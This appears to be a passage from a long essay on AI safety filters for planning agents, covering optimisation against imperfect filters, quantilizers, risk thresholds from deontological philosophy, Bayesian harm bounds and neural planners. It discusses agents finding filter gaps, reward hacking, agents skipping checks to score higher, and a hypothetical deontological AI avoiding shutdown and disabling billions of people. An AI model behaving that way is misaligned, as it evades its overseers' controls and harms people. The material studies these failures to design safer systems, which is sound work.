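A simple calculation shows why search matters so much. A planner has a million candidate plans, of which 1,000 are harmful, and all the harmful ones score above all the harmless ones. The filter is good but imperfect: it misses each harmful plan independently with probability 0.1%. The chance that it catches all 1,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Otherwise at least one gets through, and a planner that takes the best remaining plan will pick it. The probability of a harmful choice is therefore

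1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

On average, one harmful plan survives the filter along with the 999,000 harmless ones. With the same filter and list of plans, a planner that chose at random from the remaining plans would pick a harmful one about one time in a million.

| Harmful plans | Miss rate | Chance that the best remaining plan is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.99% |
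| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

To bring the risk down to 1%, the designer needs a filter that misses only one harmful plan in 100,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent, but real harmful plans come in groups of similar plans. If the 1,000 plans are variations on ten tricks, and the filter either catches or misses each trick as a whole, the risk falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. However, a symbolic filter gives the same verdict on the same plan every time, so the 0.1% describes the designer's uncertainty about where the gaps are. The planner can use any gap on every order.

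The calculation also assumes that harmful plans score higher. If harm had nothing to do with score, the best remaining plan would be harmful about one time in a million, the same as a random plan. And it assumes that the planner examines every plan. A planner that drew 1,000 plans at random and took the best permitted one would choose a harmful plan about 0.1% of the time. With 100,000 draws, it would do so 9.5% of the time. So replacing a planner with a more powerful one can make an unchanged filter much less safe.

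A related effect can occur when a program has a language model generate many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, though here the errors are in the score instead of a filter. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how true quality can improve at first as the selection becomes stricter, then get worse past a threshold. The other three possible patterns are that quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls before it rises. Which one occurs depends on how the score's errors relate to what people want.

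### When the argument loses its force

With the original goal of 100 parts by Friday, plan A already gets the maximum score. Harmful plans can match that score but not exceed it, so the planner gains nothing by searching for gaps in the filter. That may be partly why the customer-service agents in Sah and colleagues' study showed little sign of looking for ways around a block.

But a bounded goal can easily become open-ended again. If the firm asks for 100 parts as cheaply as possible, plan B ranks higher. If the planner maximises the probability of having 100 parts by Friday, it can always raise that probability slightly, perhaps by placing ten orders and cancelling nine.

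The argument also fails where harmful plans bring no advantage. A supplier with fixed prices would charge the same $50 whatever the agent said about rivals, so the agent would gain nothing by lying. The firm could sometimes remove the advantage itself, for instance by scoring the agent only on parts that arrive with a valid contract and no complaint from another customer. That score would need its own checks, because the agent could gain by making complaints harder to file.

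A filter that errs only by rejecting safe plans remains safe under any amount of search. If the miss rate is zero, the calculation gives 1 − 1¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0, and the result is the same for a billion candidates. The compiler that Zaman and Neary proved correct is such a filter, relative to its formal rule and world model.

An open-ended planner's search also covers errors in the world model, so a small error that ordinary plans would never touch can determine what the planner does. If the model wrongly predicts that some odd sequence of actions will produce 300 parts without harming anyone, the planner will choose that sequence over every ordinary one, and the proof will succeed. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites examples from simulated physics, in which systems trained to swim or walk obtained free energy from errors in how the software handled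 collisions.

All of this concerns planners that rank candidate plans explicitly. It is less clear how far it applies to a neural network, because we can't directly inspect its search, if it has one.

### Accepting any adequate plan

If choosing the best plan causes the trouble, the planner could instead choose one that is good enough, which researchers call satisficing. The firm sets a threshold, such as 80 parts, and the planner picks at random from the permitted plans that reach it. If 100,000 harmless plans reach the threshold, along with the one harmful plan that gets past the filter on average, the chance of choosing a harmful plan is about one in 100,000.

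The threshold has to be low enough for honest plans to meet. If the firm demands 150 parts, only plans that take the other customer's order are adequate. The planner will then return one of those plans, or nothing if the filter has ruled them all out. In the example, the risk is back to 63%. A manager who raises the target every quarter may, without noticing, set one that no honest plan can meet.

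The firm also gives up some parts. A plan to get 80 is adequate even on a day when 100 are on sale, so if the firm can use every part, it misses out on 20 it could have used.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the more theoretical worry that a satisficing agent might build a maximising one, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. For example, the threshold doesn't prevent the purchasing agent from hiring a broker on commission with instructions to get as many parts as possible.

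### Quantilizers

The announcement introduced a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute, that replaces the threshold with a fraction. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, γ, which gives each plan a probability. This probability could reflect how often the firm's human buyers would use the plan. The planner ranks the plans by expected score and picks one at random, weighted by γ, from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. With q = 1, the planner imitates the buyers, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the plans the buyers might use.

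Its safety guarantee has a short proof. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each plan in that fraction by at most 1/q, and reduces all the others to zero. For every plan a, then,

probability of choosing a ≤ γ(a) ÷ q

If we multiply each side by the harm that the plan would do and add up over all plans, we find that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The bound holds without a description of the harm, so it covers harms that the designer never thought of, which no list of forbidden plans can do.

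In the example with a million plans, suppose γ is equal for all the plans that pass the filter. The different ways of choosing then compare as follows:

| How the planner chooses | Chance of a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| At random from all remaining plans | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best remaining plan | 63% |

A quantilizer may also avoid the problem of the hired maximiser. If buyers almost never hand the job to an unsupervised broker, that plan has a tiny probability under γ, and the quantilizer can raise that probability by at most a factor of 1/q.

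The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one in 1,000 of the buyers' plans includes a bribe, a 0.01-quantilizer may choose bribery up to one time in ten. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, because the harms in γ can grow by a factor of 1/q without the benefits growing as much.

Repeated decisions also weaken the protection. An agent that makes two separate choices with q = 0.1 can be up to 100 times as likely as the buyers to produce a particular harmful pair. For ten choices the factor is ten billion, which offers no protection. The designer can keep the factor at ten by quantilizing the whole sequence at once, but then the agent must plan the sequence in advance, which is hard for a purchasing agent that gets new orders every week.

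Carey worked out when the guarantee is useful. Let U be the score that the designer wrote down and I everything else the designer cares about, so that the true value of a plan is U + I. If the base distribution loses at most k on average from I, and I is never positive, then

expected true value ≥ expected U − k ÷ q

No other strategy limited to the demonstrated plans guarantees more for the same degree of departure from the demonstrations. But if I has a lower bound and no upper bound, meaning that the written score may badly underrate a plan, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has the better guarantee. If I has neither bound, only imitation has any guarantee.

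Carey then tested quantilizers trained on human play in three simulated games, each with a misleading score. In one, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, so an ordinary learning agent parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In another, a one-legged robot got points for leaning forward, and fell over. In the third, video pinball, an agent could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. In all three, quantilizers got better true scores than the optimising agents. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only with the robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. A firm might therefore get most of the safety, and sometimes better results, by training an agent to imitate its buyers.

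Randomness also has a drawback in language models. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) compares picking the top-scoring answer from n samples with a randomised version of the same choice. If the errors in the score follow a normal distribution, then as n grows, ever larger errors inflate the top score, while the randomised choice keeps the average error finite. But the top-scoring answer also beats an ordinary answer on that score almost every time, a rate the randomised choice never reaches.

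### Lists of allowed plans

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should work within a set of approved strategies, rather than consider every conceivable plan except those on a forbidden list. This challenges the second premise. When the planner becomes able to think of new plans, the forbidden list has new gaps, but the new plans aren't added to the approved list.

The purchasing agent's allowed list (look up stock, order at list price, pay invoices) blocks everything in the table at the start of this section. But if its goal is "as many parts as possible", the agent can still order from every supplier it can find until the firm runs out of money or other buyers have nothing left to buy. The list allows each order, and the harm comes from the total. Eurisko's fuel ships are a real example of the same gap. The rules expressly allowed ships to trade places, but hardly anyone had used the move except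 in desperation.

The firm can add a limit to the list, such as 100 parts a week, but this works by making the goal bounded again.

The drawbacks of an allowed list are also greater for open-ended goals. Someone who asks for 100 parts loses little if the agent can't think of anything new. But someone who asks for as many as possible presumably hopes the agent will find a supplier or a method that the staff have overlooked, and any such method has to wait for a person's approval. Approving whole categories speeds this up, but every broad category lets back in some of the neighbouring plans that the list was meant to exclude.

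### Learning the point of a patch

Another proposal is for the agent to treat patches as examples of a general rule. The standard illustration is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds the rule "don't break white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one, then a red one. The robot should infer that it shouldn't break vases, without needing a rule for each colour. More ambitiously, it should learn from many such corrections to infer restrictions that nobody has mentioned.

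For the purchasing agent, the bans on the login, the impersonation and the payment to a warehouse worker all suggest a single rule against taking parts that someone else has ordered. That rule would also block the last two plans in the table.

Whether this works may depend on which explanation of the patches is simplest. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so a learner that prefers simple rules will tend to find it. But "avoid whatever makes the owner add a patch" is also simple and fits every example. An agent that learned this rule could satisfy it by hiding the broken vase. The firm can reduce this danger by having the learner write its rule as a formula, then showing the manager plans on which two candidate formulas give different verdicts, as with the ambiguous permission rule.

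Without generalisation, a filter needs at least one example of every kind of harmful plan, and collecting them all is a serious problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that seeing all K kinds of bad output at least once takes on the order of K log K random examples, even if every example is bad and all the kinds are equally common. With 1,000 kinds of harmful plan, 1,000 random examples would leave about 368 kinds unseen, and 5,000 would still leave about seven. A planner that obeys every earlier patch never repeats a kind of harmful plan, so the firm would need only 1,000 incidents, but each would harm somebody.

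Current language models do not reliably generalise when they write patches. Liu and colleagues found that their patches often closed the shallow version of a loophole but left the underlying mechanism in place. In the purchasing example, such a patch would ban the login but still allow the phone call.

A designer can test for the difference. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) studies coding agents that pass a test by finding the answer, for instance in the project's version history, instead of solving the problem. It distinguishes "route closure", where replaying the recorded trick no longer works, from "empirical channel closure", where fresh attempts do not reach the answer by any route. On one task, a second copy of the protected material remained after the first repair, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After the researchers removed that copy too,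 new attempts with two models did not reach the answer.

For the purchasing firm, the equivalent would be to rerun the planner after each patch, with the same open-ended goal and a simulated supplier, and check whether the other customer still gets its parts. A clean result applies only to the planners tested and the amount of search they did. With the numbers used earlier, a test that drew 1,000 plans would miss a harmful choice 99.9% of the time, even though a planner that searched all million would make a harmful choice more than half the time.

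## What should a filter do when every plan carries some risk?

Even plan A, the honest purchase, could hurt someone. Suppose there is a 0.9% chance that the supplier's staff will fill the order with parts they had promised to a hospital by telephone. The firm's rule, "never take parts promised to someone else", is clear only for plans that certainly take such parts or certainly don't.

### Why a limit on risk is hard to set

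Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raises this problem for moral theories that contain absolute prohibitions. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) considers three possible answers and finds fault with each.

A filter could reject every plan with any chance of harm, but this would rule out nearly every plan. Huemer points out that almost any action might break a promise the person has forgotten making. A filter could instead reject only plans that are certain to do harm, but that rule would hardly ever apply because almost nothing is certain. It would allow a plan with a 99% chance of taking the hospital's parts.

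The obvious compromise is a limit, such as 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports the complaint that any such number is arbitrary, since nobody can say why it should be 1% and not 0.5%. A designer could live with that, as engineers do. It is harder to live with the fact that a planner can get round the limit by dividing a risk into small pieces. If the purchasing agent places 100 orders, each with a 0.9% chance of harm, every one passes. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one order does harm is

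1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰ ≈ 60%

A planner with the goal "as many parts as possible" would simply place every order that passes.

Jackson and Smith have an example that makes judging each order by itself hard to defend. Two skiers are heading down a mountain, and each is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander with a rifle can stop them only by shooting them. The bystander's moral theory permits killing someone who is doing this on purpose, but never someone who is doing it unknowingly. Suppose the limit on the risk of killing an innocent person is 10%, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. The bystander may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so shooting both is over the limit.

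If each shot counts separately, the bystander is allowed to shoot both skiers with two bullets. But if a skilled marksman could kill both with one bullet, that single shot would carry the full 15% risk. It seems absurd for the number of bullets to matter. A plan filter has the same weakness if its decision depends on whether the planner submits 100 orders as one plan or as 100 plans.

### Other ways of counting risk

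*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) replies to Jackson and Smith. As the encyclopedia describes it, the paper proposes applying the limit separately to each person who might be wronged. Neither skier has more than an 8% chance of being wronged, so the bystander may shoot both, with any number of bullets. Similarly, 100 orders that each put a different customer at a 0.9% risk would all pass.

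Huemer describes a case where a limit on the risk to each person permits the worse plan. A soldier can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10% per person forbids shooting the brother but allows destroying the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has a 10% chance of dying. The limit also fails when many small risks fall on the same person, as they would if all 100 orders might take parts from the same hospital.

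A filter could instead keep a running total and reject any plan that takes the agent's accumulated risk over a limit. This stops the agent from getting a risky plan through by dividing it into smaller ones. Huemer objects that it would also rule out any criminal justice system, because even very careful courts will punish some innocent people over millions of trials. A purchasing agent with a total risk limit of 1% would also have to stop after about 1,000 orders if each order carried a 0.001% risk.

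It is also unclear whose risks belong in the total. Huemer imagines jurors who need stronger evidence because they have already convicted someone on an earlier jury. If each agent has its own total, a firm can start a fresh copy whenever one reaches its limit, but if all agents share a total, one may have to refuse a harmless order because of what another did yesterday. A shared annual allowance seems workable for a firm, provided that someone decides how much harm the whole operation may risk, though it is a less absolute rule than "never take parts promised to someone else".

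The encyclopedia describes a way to get a similar effect from scores, by capping the total value of benefits. Suppose everything the agent ever achieves is worth at most 100 points, and each harm subtracts 1,000. No benefit can then justify a plan that is certain to cause harm, though a large one can justify a risk of up to 10%. If the cap covers all the agent's plans together, it also limits risk divided among many plans. The agent accepts a plan with probability p of harm only if the plan gains at least 1,000 × p points. As long as the agent keeps the points it has earned, its gains add up to at most 100, so the probabilities add up to at most 10%. A hundred orders with a 0.9% risk each would exceed that limit. Raising the penalty for each harm to 10,000 points lowers the limit to 1%.

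The drawback is that the agent becomes extremely cautious near the cap. Once it has 99 of its 100 points, it refuses any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of harm, even if the plan would do a lot of good.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to show that one limit is not arbitrary. He uses stochastic dominance: option X dominates option Y if X is at least as likely as Y to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. In his example, a man has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. If he made no promise, the game is better than painting. Painting dominates if the chance that he promised is at least 50%. Below 50%, the game is more likely to reach the level "at least as good as an enjoyable game", so neither option dominates.

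This gives a principled threshold, but it is far too high for a safety filter. A filter using it would pass a plan with a 49% chance of taking the hospital's parts. Tarsney also calls his answer to the problem of combined risks "intuitively imperfect".

Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests that we can measure risk by how abnormal things would have to be for the harm to occur, as well as by probability. If a filter ranked events only by abnormality, an agent would gain nothing by dividing a risk, because "one of these 100 orders goes wrong" would rank the same as the least abnormal way for a single order to go wrong. But the 60% chance of harm would remain.

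### Rounding off small risks

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, offers a decision rule for AI systems that puts duties strictly above value while tolerating small risks. Each outcome has a "deontic weight", which measures how well the agent upholds its duties in that outcome. If killing one person has a weight of −1, killing two has a weight of −2. The agent then does the following:

1. It works out the expected deontic weight of each act.
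2. It rounds each result to the nearest multiple of a step n, which depends on the context.
3. It chooses the act with the highest rounded weight, and breaks ties by expected value, without rounding.

Without the second step, the agent would give up any amount of value to reduce a risk by a billionth. Suppose the purchasing agent gives a weight of −1 to each customer who loses parts, and the step is 0.1:

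| Plan | Chance of harm | Customers who would lose parts | Expected weight | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest order | 0.9% | 1 | −0.009 | 0 |
| Honest order that could disrupt a shared shipment | 0.9% | 40 | −0.36 | −0.4 |
| Plan C | 100% | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The agent treats the first order as if it carried no risk, and chooses it over the others no matter how much they would earn. A rule that ignored all small probabilities would treat both honest orders the same way. Barrington rounds the expected weight, not the probability, so a small chance of a very large harm still counts.

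The rule also gives an answer when every option is bad. If one plan has a 61% chance of harming a customer and another has a 62% chance, both round to −0.6 and the agent picks the more valuable plan. But near a rounding boundary, a tiny difference in risk can decide the choice. A 64.9% risk rounds to −0.6 and a 65.1% risk to −0.7, and no amount of value can make up for the extra 0.2 percentage points. Barrington accepts this, because an agent that always let value justify a little more risk would just be maximising expected value. The choice of step can be called arbitrary just as easily as a 1% limit can. With a step of 0.1, the agent ignores any risk below 5% of harming a single customer.

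*Deontological decision theory* (2022), Barrington's thesis, contains a version closer to a plan filter. This version first removes acts whose expected duty value is too low, then maximises expected value among the rest.

### Ronnie's revolver

Barrington illustrates an odd consequence of his rule with a man called Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, and only one chamber is loaded.

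| | The first chamber is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a small fright |
| Don't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

With a rounding step of 0.1, the expected weight of pulling the trigger, −0.01, rounds to zero, so the choice depends on value. If 1,000 lives are at risk, not pulling would lose ten lives on average. Pulling would lose a hundredth of a life on average and would probably frighten someone, so Ronnie should pull.

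If Ronnie learns that the first chamber is loaded, his duty forbids him to pull the trigger, however many others die, because doing so would certainly kill Amber. If he learns that another chamber is loaded, he has no reason to pull the trigger and frighten her. So he should not pull it in either case, yet he should pull it while he doesn't know which chamber is loaded. This violates the sure-thing principle, a standard axiom of decision theory, which says that if an agent ought to choose an option given that E is true, and also given that E is false, it ought to choose that option without knowing whether E is true.

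Barrington thinks the result makes sense for someone with absolute duties, because Ronnie's uncertainty makes the risk small enough to permit while the benefit still counts. But the result also gives Ronnie a reason not to look inside the revolver. If he looks, he won't pull, and there is a 1% chance that 1,000 people will die. Not looking has the same rounded weight and a higher expected value.

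If a purchasing agent's score gives the firm's gain more weight than the other customer's loss, the agent scores higher by not asking whether anyone has reserved the parts. A designer who uses this kind of rule should also require the agent to ask, just as the lunar rover's executor required measurements before an irreversible action.

Critics could call an agent irrational if it violates the sure-thing principle. The usual argument is that someone can lead such an agent through a series of choices that leaves it worse off than it needed to be. Barrington replies that "worse off" refers to outcomes, and that an agent with absolute duties does not judge acts by outcomes alone, so it has not failed by its own standards when it gives up value to keep a duty. This is a fair defence of the agent's consistency, but it won't reassure a designer who wanted the agent to check the chamber.

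Another objection is that training would gradually turn such an agent into an ordinary maximiser, because breaking its duties would sometimes earn more reward. Barrington replies that this depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a drug cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. An ordinary learning agent gets a reward whenever the patient survives with the headache gone. Barrington would penalise the agent for prescribing the drug, whether or not it works. This requires trainers to judge how risky each choice was, which is harder than seeing how it turned out.

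To handle divided risks, Barrington suggests in a footnote that the rounding could become finer once the agent has taken some risk. A second order might then need a risk below 4% instead of 5%, and later orders a lower risk still. This amounts to keeping a running total of risk, so it prevents the agent from splitting a large risk into small ones, but the agent would still eventually have to stop.

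Barrington wants absolute constraints mainly because they guard against mistaken goals. An AI system that concludes it should kill millions of people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to be right. A constraint that ignores the system's reasons will therefore usually improve its behaviour in such a case.

### A cautious estimate of harm

All these rules depend on a probability of harm, and the agent's own estimate may be wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a filter can put an upper limit on the true probability without knowing which theory of the world is correct.

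Bengio and colleagues have the filter use the highest estimate of harm among the theories that remain plausible. They compare the filter to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If the filter averaged all their estimates, the other members could outvote the one who is right. Taking the highest of all the estimates is safe, but a single absurd theory could then block every plan.

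The filter starts by giving each theory a prior probability. As data come in, it updates these to posterior probabilities using Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories by posterior and puts a theory on its shortlist if

posterior ≥ α × (its own posterior + the posteriors of all higher-ranked theories)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The theorem is that, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

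true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any shortlisted theory

The proof works because data tend to favour the theory that produced them. When the data come from the true theory, 1 ÷ (posterior of the true theory) does not rise on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This bound is more than α, and the sum in the brackets is never more than 1, so the true theory stays on the shortlist. The highest estimate on the list is therefore at least as high as the true one.

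Suppose the purchasing agent has four theories about the supplier's records, which all began with a prior of 25%:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the order takes someone's parts |
|---|---|---|
| The records are complete | 70% | 0.1% |
| Staff sometimes forget to record telephone orders | 25% | 2% |
| The records run a day late | 4% | 40% |
| The records omit most reservations | 1% | 90% |

The posterior-weighted average chance of harm is about 3%, so the order would pass a 5% limit. With α = 0.02, the shortlist contains the first three theories, and their highest estimate is 40%, so the filter rejects the order. This bound holds with 90% probability, because 0.02 is less than 0.1 × 0.25. For 99%, α would have to be below 0.0025, which would add the fourth theory to the shortlist and raise the highest estimate to 90%. Calling the supplier could reverse the rejection. If the call cut the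 third theory's posterior to 1%, that theory would leave the shortlist for α = 0.02, the highest estimate would fall to 2%, and the order would pass.

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. If every candidate assumes that the supplier's staff are honest, the bound doesn't cover a supplier whose staff sell the same parts twice. Even when the true theory is present, the designer doesn't know its prior and so can't be sure that α is small enough. With a million equally likely theories, a 90% guarantee needs an α below one in ten million, and the shortlist may then contain some very strange theories. Bengio and colleagues also prove that, when the data are independent and come from a fixed source, the filter can eventually rely on the one theory with the highest product of posterior and chance of harm, but they don't show how much data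 this takes.

The method is attractive because nobody has to define harm as a formula, since the theories can disagree about what counts as harm. They still need some data about it, and an agent might tamper with the records so that they no longer show harm. If the recording system has worked so far, a small enough α keeps the theory "harm is what happened" on the shortlist alongside "harm is what the system recorded". The filter can then reject the first attempt at tampering if the "what happened" theory counts tampering as harmful.

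Bengio and colleagues tested the filters in a simulated game. In each round, an agent chooses one of ten levers and receives a random reward. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones, one of 1,024 possible lists, determines each lever's average reward. If a reward exceeds a certain level, an explosion ends the game, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. The game also ends if the filter rejects every lever, or after 25 rounds.

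With α close to 0, the filter rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it seldom rejected anything, and the agent often died. The filter also usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. With α in between, it performed much like a filter that used the average estimate, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem gives a guarantee, but in this game the safe settings left the agent few actions it could take. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour for the agent.

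The same experiment shows how small risks add up across actions. For comparison, one filter used the true probabilities, which a filter would not normally have. With a limit of 10% per action, its agents still died often. An agent that takes a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds has a 93% chance of dying (1 − 0.9²⁵). Even a filter with accurate estimates of harm therefore needs to limit the total risk.

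### When no plan passes

A stricter filter will more often reject every plan. If that happened in the lever game, the agent could stop at no risk. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rules also always allow the agent to stop.

A filter can fall back on doing nothing only if the rules are all prohibitions and stopping is harmless. Suppose a purchasing agent must pay for goods on delivery and must not pay without a manager's approval. The goods arrive while the manager is on a flight. Paying breaks the second rule, and not paying breaks the first. The agent can follow both rules on most days, when the manager is available, so a check of the rules before deployment could easily miss the conflict.

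Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, argue that agents in open environments will inevitably face conflicts like this. They distinguish rules that contradict each other, which designers can often fix in advance, from rules that conflict only in particular situations. These situational conflicts can arise because the agent has too little time, space or fuel, because obeying one rule makes it impossible to obey another, or because the agent doesn't know enough.

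In one simulation by Jones and colleagues, an uncrewed ship has urgent orders to return to port when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard. The ship can safely go back ten nautical miles, but the sailor may be up to 15 miles behind. The researchers ran 1,000 versions of this scenario with policies that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of returning. Some policies did well on both, but they sometimes made the ship turn away after spotting the sailor. Adding a narrow hard constraint, never to abandon a sailor once spotted, left performance nearly unchanged.

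In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the drone ship can reach only one. Ranking the rules can't help, because the same duty applies to all four ships. The best of three strategies multiplied the ransom each ship would fetch by the chance of saving it. When two of the merchants had new water cannons, a version that didn't account for them wasted effort on ships that could defend themselves.

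In a third scenario, which Jones and colleagues describe without results, the ship must both stop a pirate attack and inspect an unknown object adrift in the shipping lane. It sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, deals with the pirates, and inspects the object later. This outcome is better because the ship finds a plan that was not on the original list and breaks neither rule.

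Jones and colleagues also want agents to reinterpret their constraints, for example by treating a duty as a cost. This may be sensible for a ship's captain, but a constraint that the agent can turn into a cost is no longer a hard constraint. Their proposal to look for further plans is safer for a filter, since any plan the agent finds must still pass every rule. Jones and colleagues did not ask people what they would have done in these scenarios, so the judgments about what humans expect are their own.

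A designer can also prevent some dead ends by requiring that the agent have a permitted way to stop after every step of a plan. The purchasing agent would then have to get the manager's approval for the payment before placing the order. If the manager refused, the firm would go without some parts, but it wouldn't break a promise, as it would by refusing to pay after delivery.

If the agent still has no permitted option, and even stopping would break a rule, it needs some way to choose among bad options. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) notes that a simple limit on risk gives no reason to prefer a thousand deaths to human extinction if both exceed the limit. Barrington's rule does rank them. But a designer should let the agent use such a ranking only when stopping would also break a rule. Otherwise a planner could gain by waiting until Thursday night, when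 no honest supplier can deliver by Friday, and then picking the least bad of the forbidden plans.

### Could the rules themselves lead to catastrophe?

D'Alessandro's main argument, which is more radical, is that AI systems that follow deontology could conclude that humanity should die out. Deontology is the family of moral theories based on duties instead of outcomes, and systems that follow it sound safe because those duties include not harming people.

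Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. The anti-natalist argument, associated with the philosopher David Benatar, applies a similar idea to having children. Creating a person causes all the pains of that person's life as well as all the pleasures. If causing harm is permissible only when the benefits are far greater, and the pleasures of a typical life are not far greater than the pains, then having children is wrong.

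The paralysis argument, which D'Alessandro takes from Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, extends this to almost everything. Driving to a shop slightly changes other people's day, which changes when some of them conceive children and therefore who is born. The driver has then helped to cause all the harms that these people and their descendants will suffer and inflict. The drive also causes great benefits, but they don't dramatically outweigh the harms. Staying at home only allows harms to happen, which many deontologists consider less serious than causing them, so on this argument people should do as little as possible.

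D'Alessandro gives several reasons why an AI system that accepted these conclusions might not switch itself off. People tend to replace a system that refuses to work, or modify it so that it can't shut itself down. The system may then expect people to use it, or a successor it considers a future version of itself, to help create enormous numbers of new people. If its duty is to minimise its own future violations, it could decide that disabling about ten billion people now is better than helping to bring 10²³ into existence. Even a system that refused to use force might think it permissible to persuade world leaders that humanity should stop having children.

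One reply is that these duties are relative to the agent. A duty not to kill does not require an agent to minimise killing, so an AI that thinks it is wrong to have children need not stop others from having them. D'Alessandro accepts this on the most common reading of these duties, but points out that some philosophers think a person may break a duty now to avoid breaking it more often later.

Unruh replies directly to the paralysis argument, claiming that if an action doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance, the reason against causing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Driving to the shop changes who will be born but, leaving accidents aside, makes no particular person's prospects worse. D'Alessandro thinks this reply is correct. The reply would not excuse Huemer's random missile, because the missile raises the risk for everyone in the ten cities.

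The argument is also weaker against a plan filter than against an AI whose goal is to do its duty. A filter removes plans without giving the agent a new goal. An agent that has to buy 100 parts gains nothing by sterilising humanity, and a do-no-harm test would reject that plan anyway. The danger returns if the designer has the agent minimise violations of the rule over its whole future. Barrington's rule comes close to this if the deontic weight of an act includes violations that the agent expects to commit later. A designer can avoid the problem by applying the rule only to what the agent does in the plan under review and to the risks it has already taken.

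D'Alessandro doubts that combining strict safety rules with a deontological system would be coherent. Suppose the system believes it has a duty to promote human extinction, and a safety rule forbids this. In a plan filter, the hard constraint formally overrides the duty. But the system would still have the duty as its goal, so its planner would look for the nearest unblocked strategy.

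## Does a filter still work when plans are made inside a neural network?

A symbolic planner builds every plan from listed actions, so a program can test each action before the planner adds it. A neural network has no such list. It produces a plan through billions of multiplications and additions, and nobody can identify the step at which it rejected an alternative plan. A filter therefore can't act during the search, and has to check the plan the network writes down and the actions it then proposes.

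### What a filter can still check

Rules about observable actions still work when a neural network makes the plans. The automaton for "never log in without permission" reads a sequence of states, regardless of what produced them. The lunar rover's theorem holds for any planner for the same reason, and Soteria's runtime monitor let no violation through with any of four language models.

A filter that reads only an agent's plan cannot enforce a rule about the agent's internal reasoning if different reasoning can produce the same plan. Suppose two purchasing agents both write "ask the supplier for a discount". One asks because suppliers often agree. The other has worked out that the supplier believes a false rumour about a cheaper rival, and asks in order to profit from it. The filter receives the same text from both agents, so it has to give both the same verdict, even if the rule allows one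 and forbids the other.

| Rule | What the checker needs | With a neural planner |
|---|---|---|
| Log in only with permission | The actions and the supplier's replies | Works as before |
| Say nothing false about prices | The messages and a record of real prices | Works if a program can tell what each message claims |
| Do not leave the other customer worse off | Predictions of what happens with and without each action | Works as well as a separate world model predicts |
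| Do not intend the supplier to hold a false belief | The scores the agent would give to other plans | Needs experiments on the agent's behaviour |
| Never consider deceiving anyone | Every option the agent considered | No reliable test |

Even the experiments on behaviour are unreliable. Adding a sentence about explosives changed GPT-4's answer, but for reasons that may have had nothing to do with its intentions.

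The firm also loses the ability to prove that no permitted plan exists. A symbolic planner can prove this by exhausting its search, but a neural network may fail to offer a permitted plan even when one exists.

The network may also depart from the plan it wrote, as Soteria's agents could, because it computes each action afresh from everything it has read. A monitor can catch the departure, but the reasons may never appear in writing. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a checker has less to read.

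### Deep Deceptiveness

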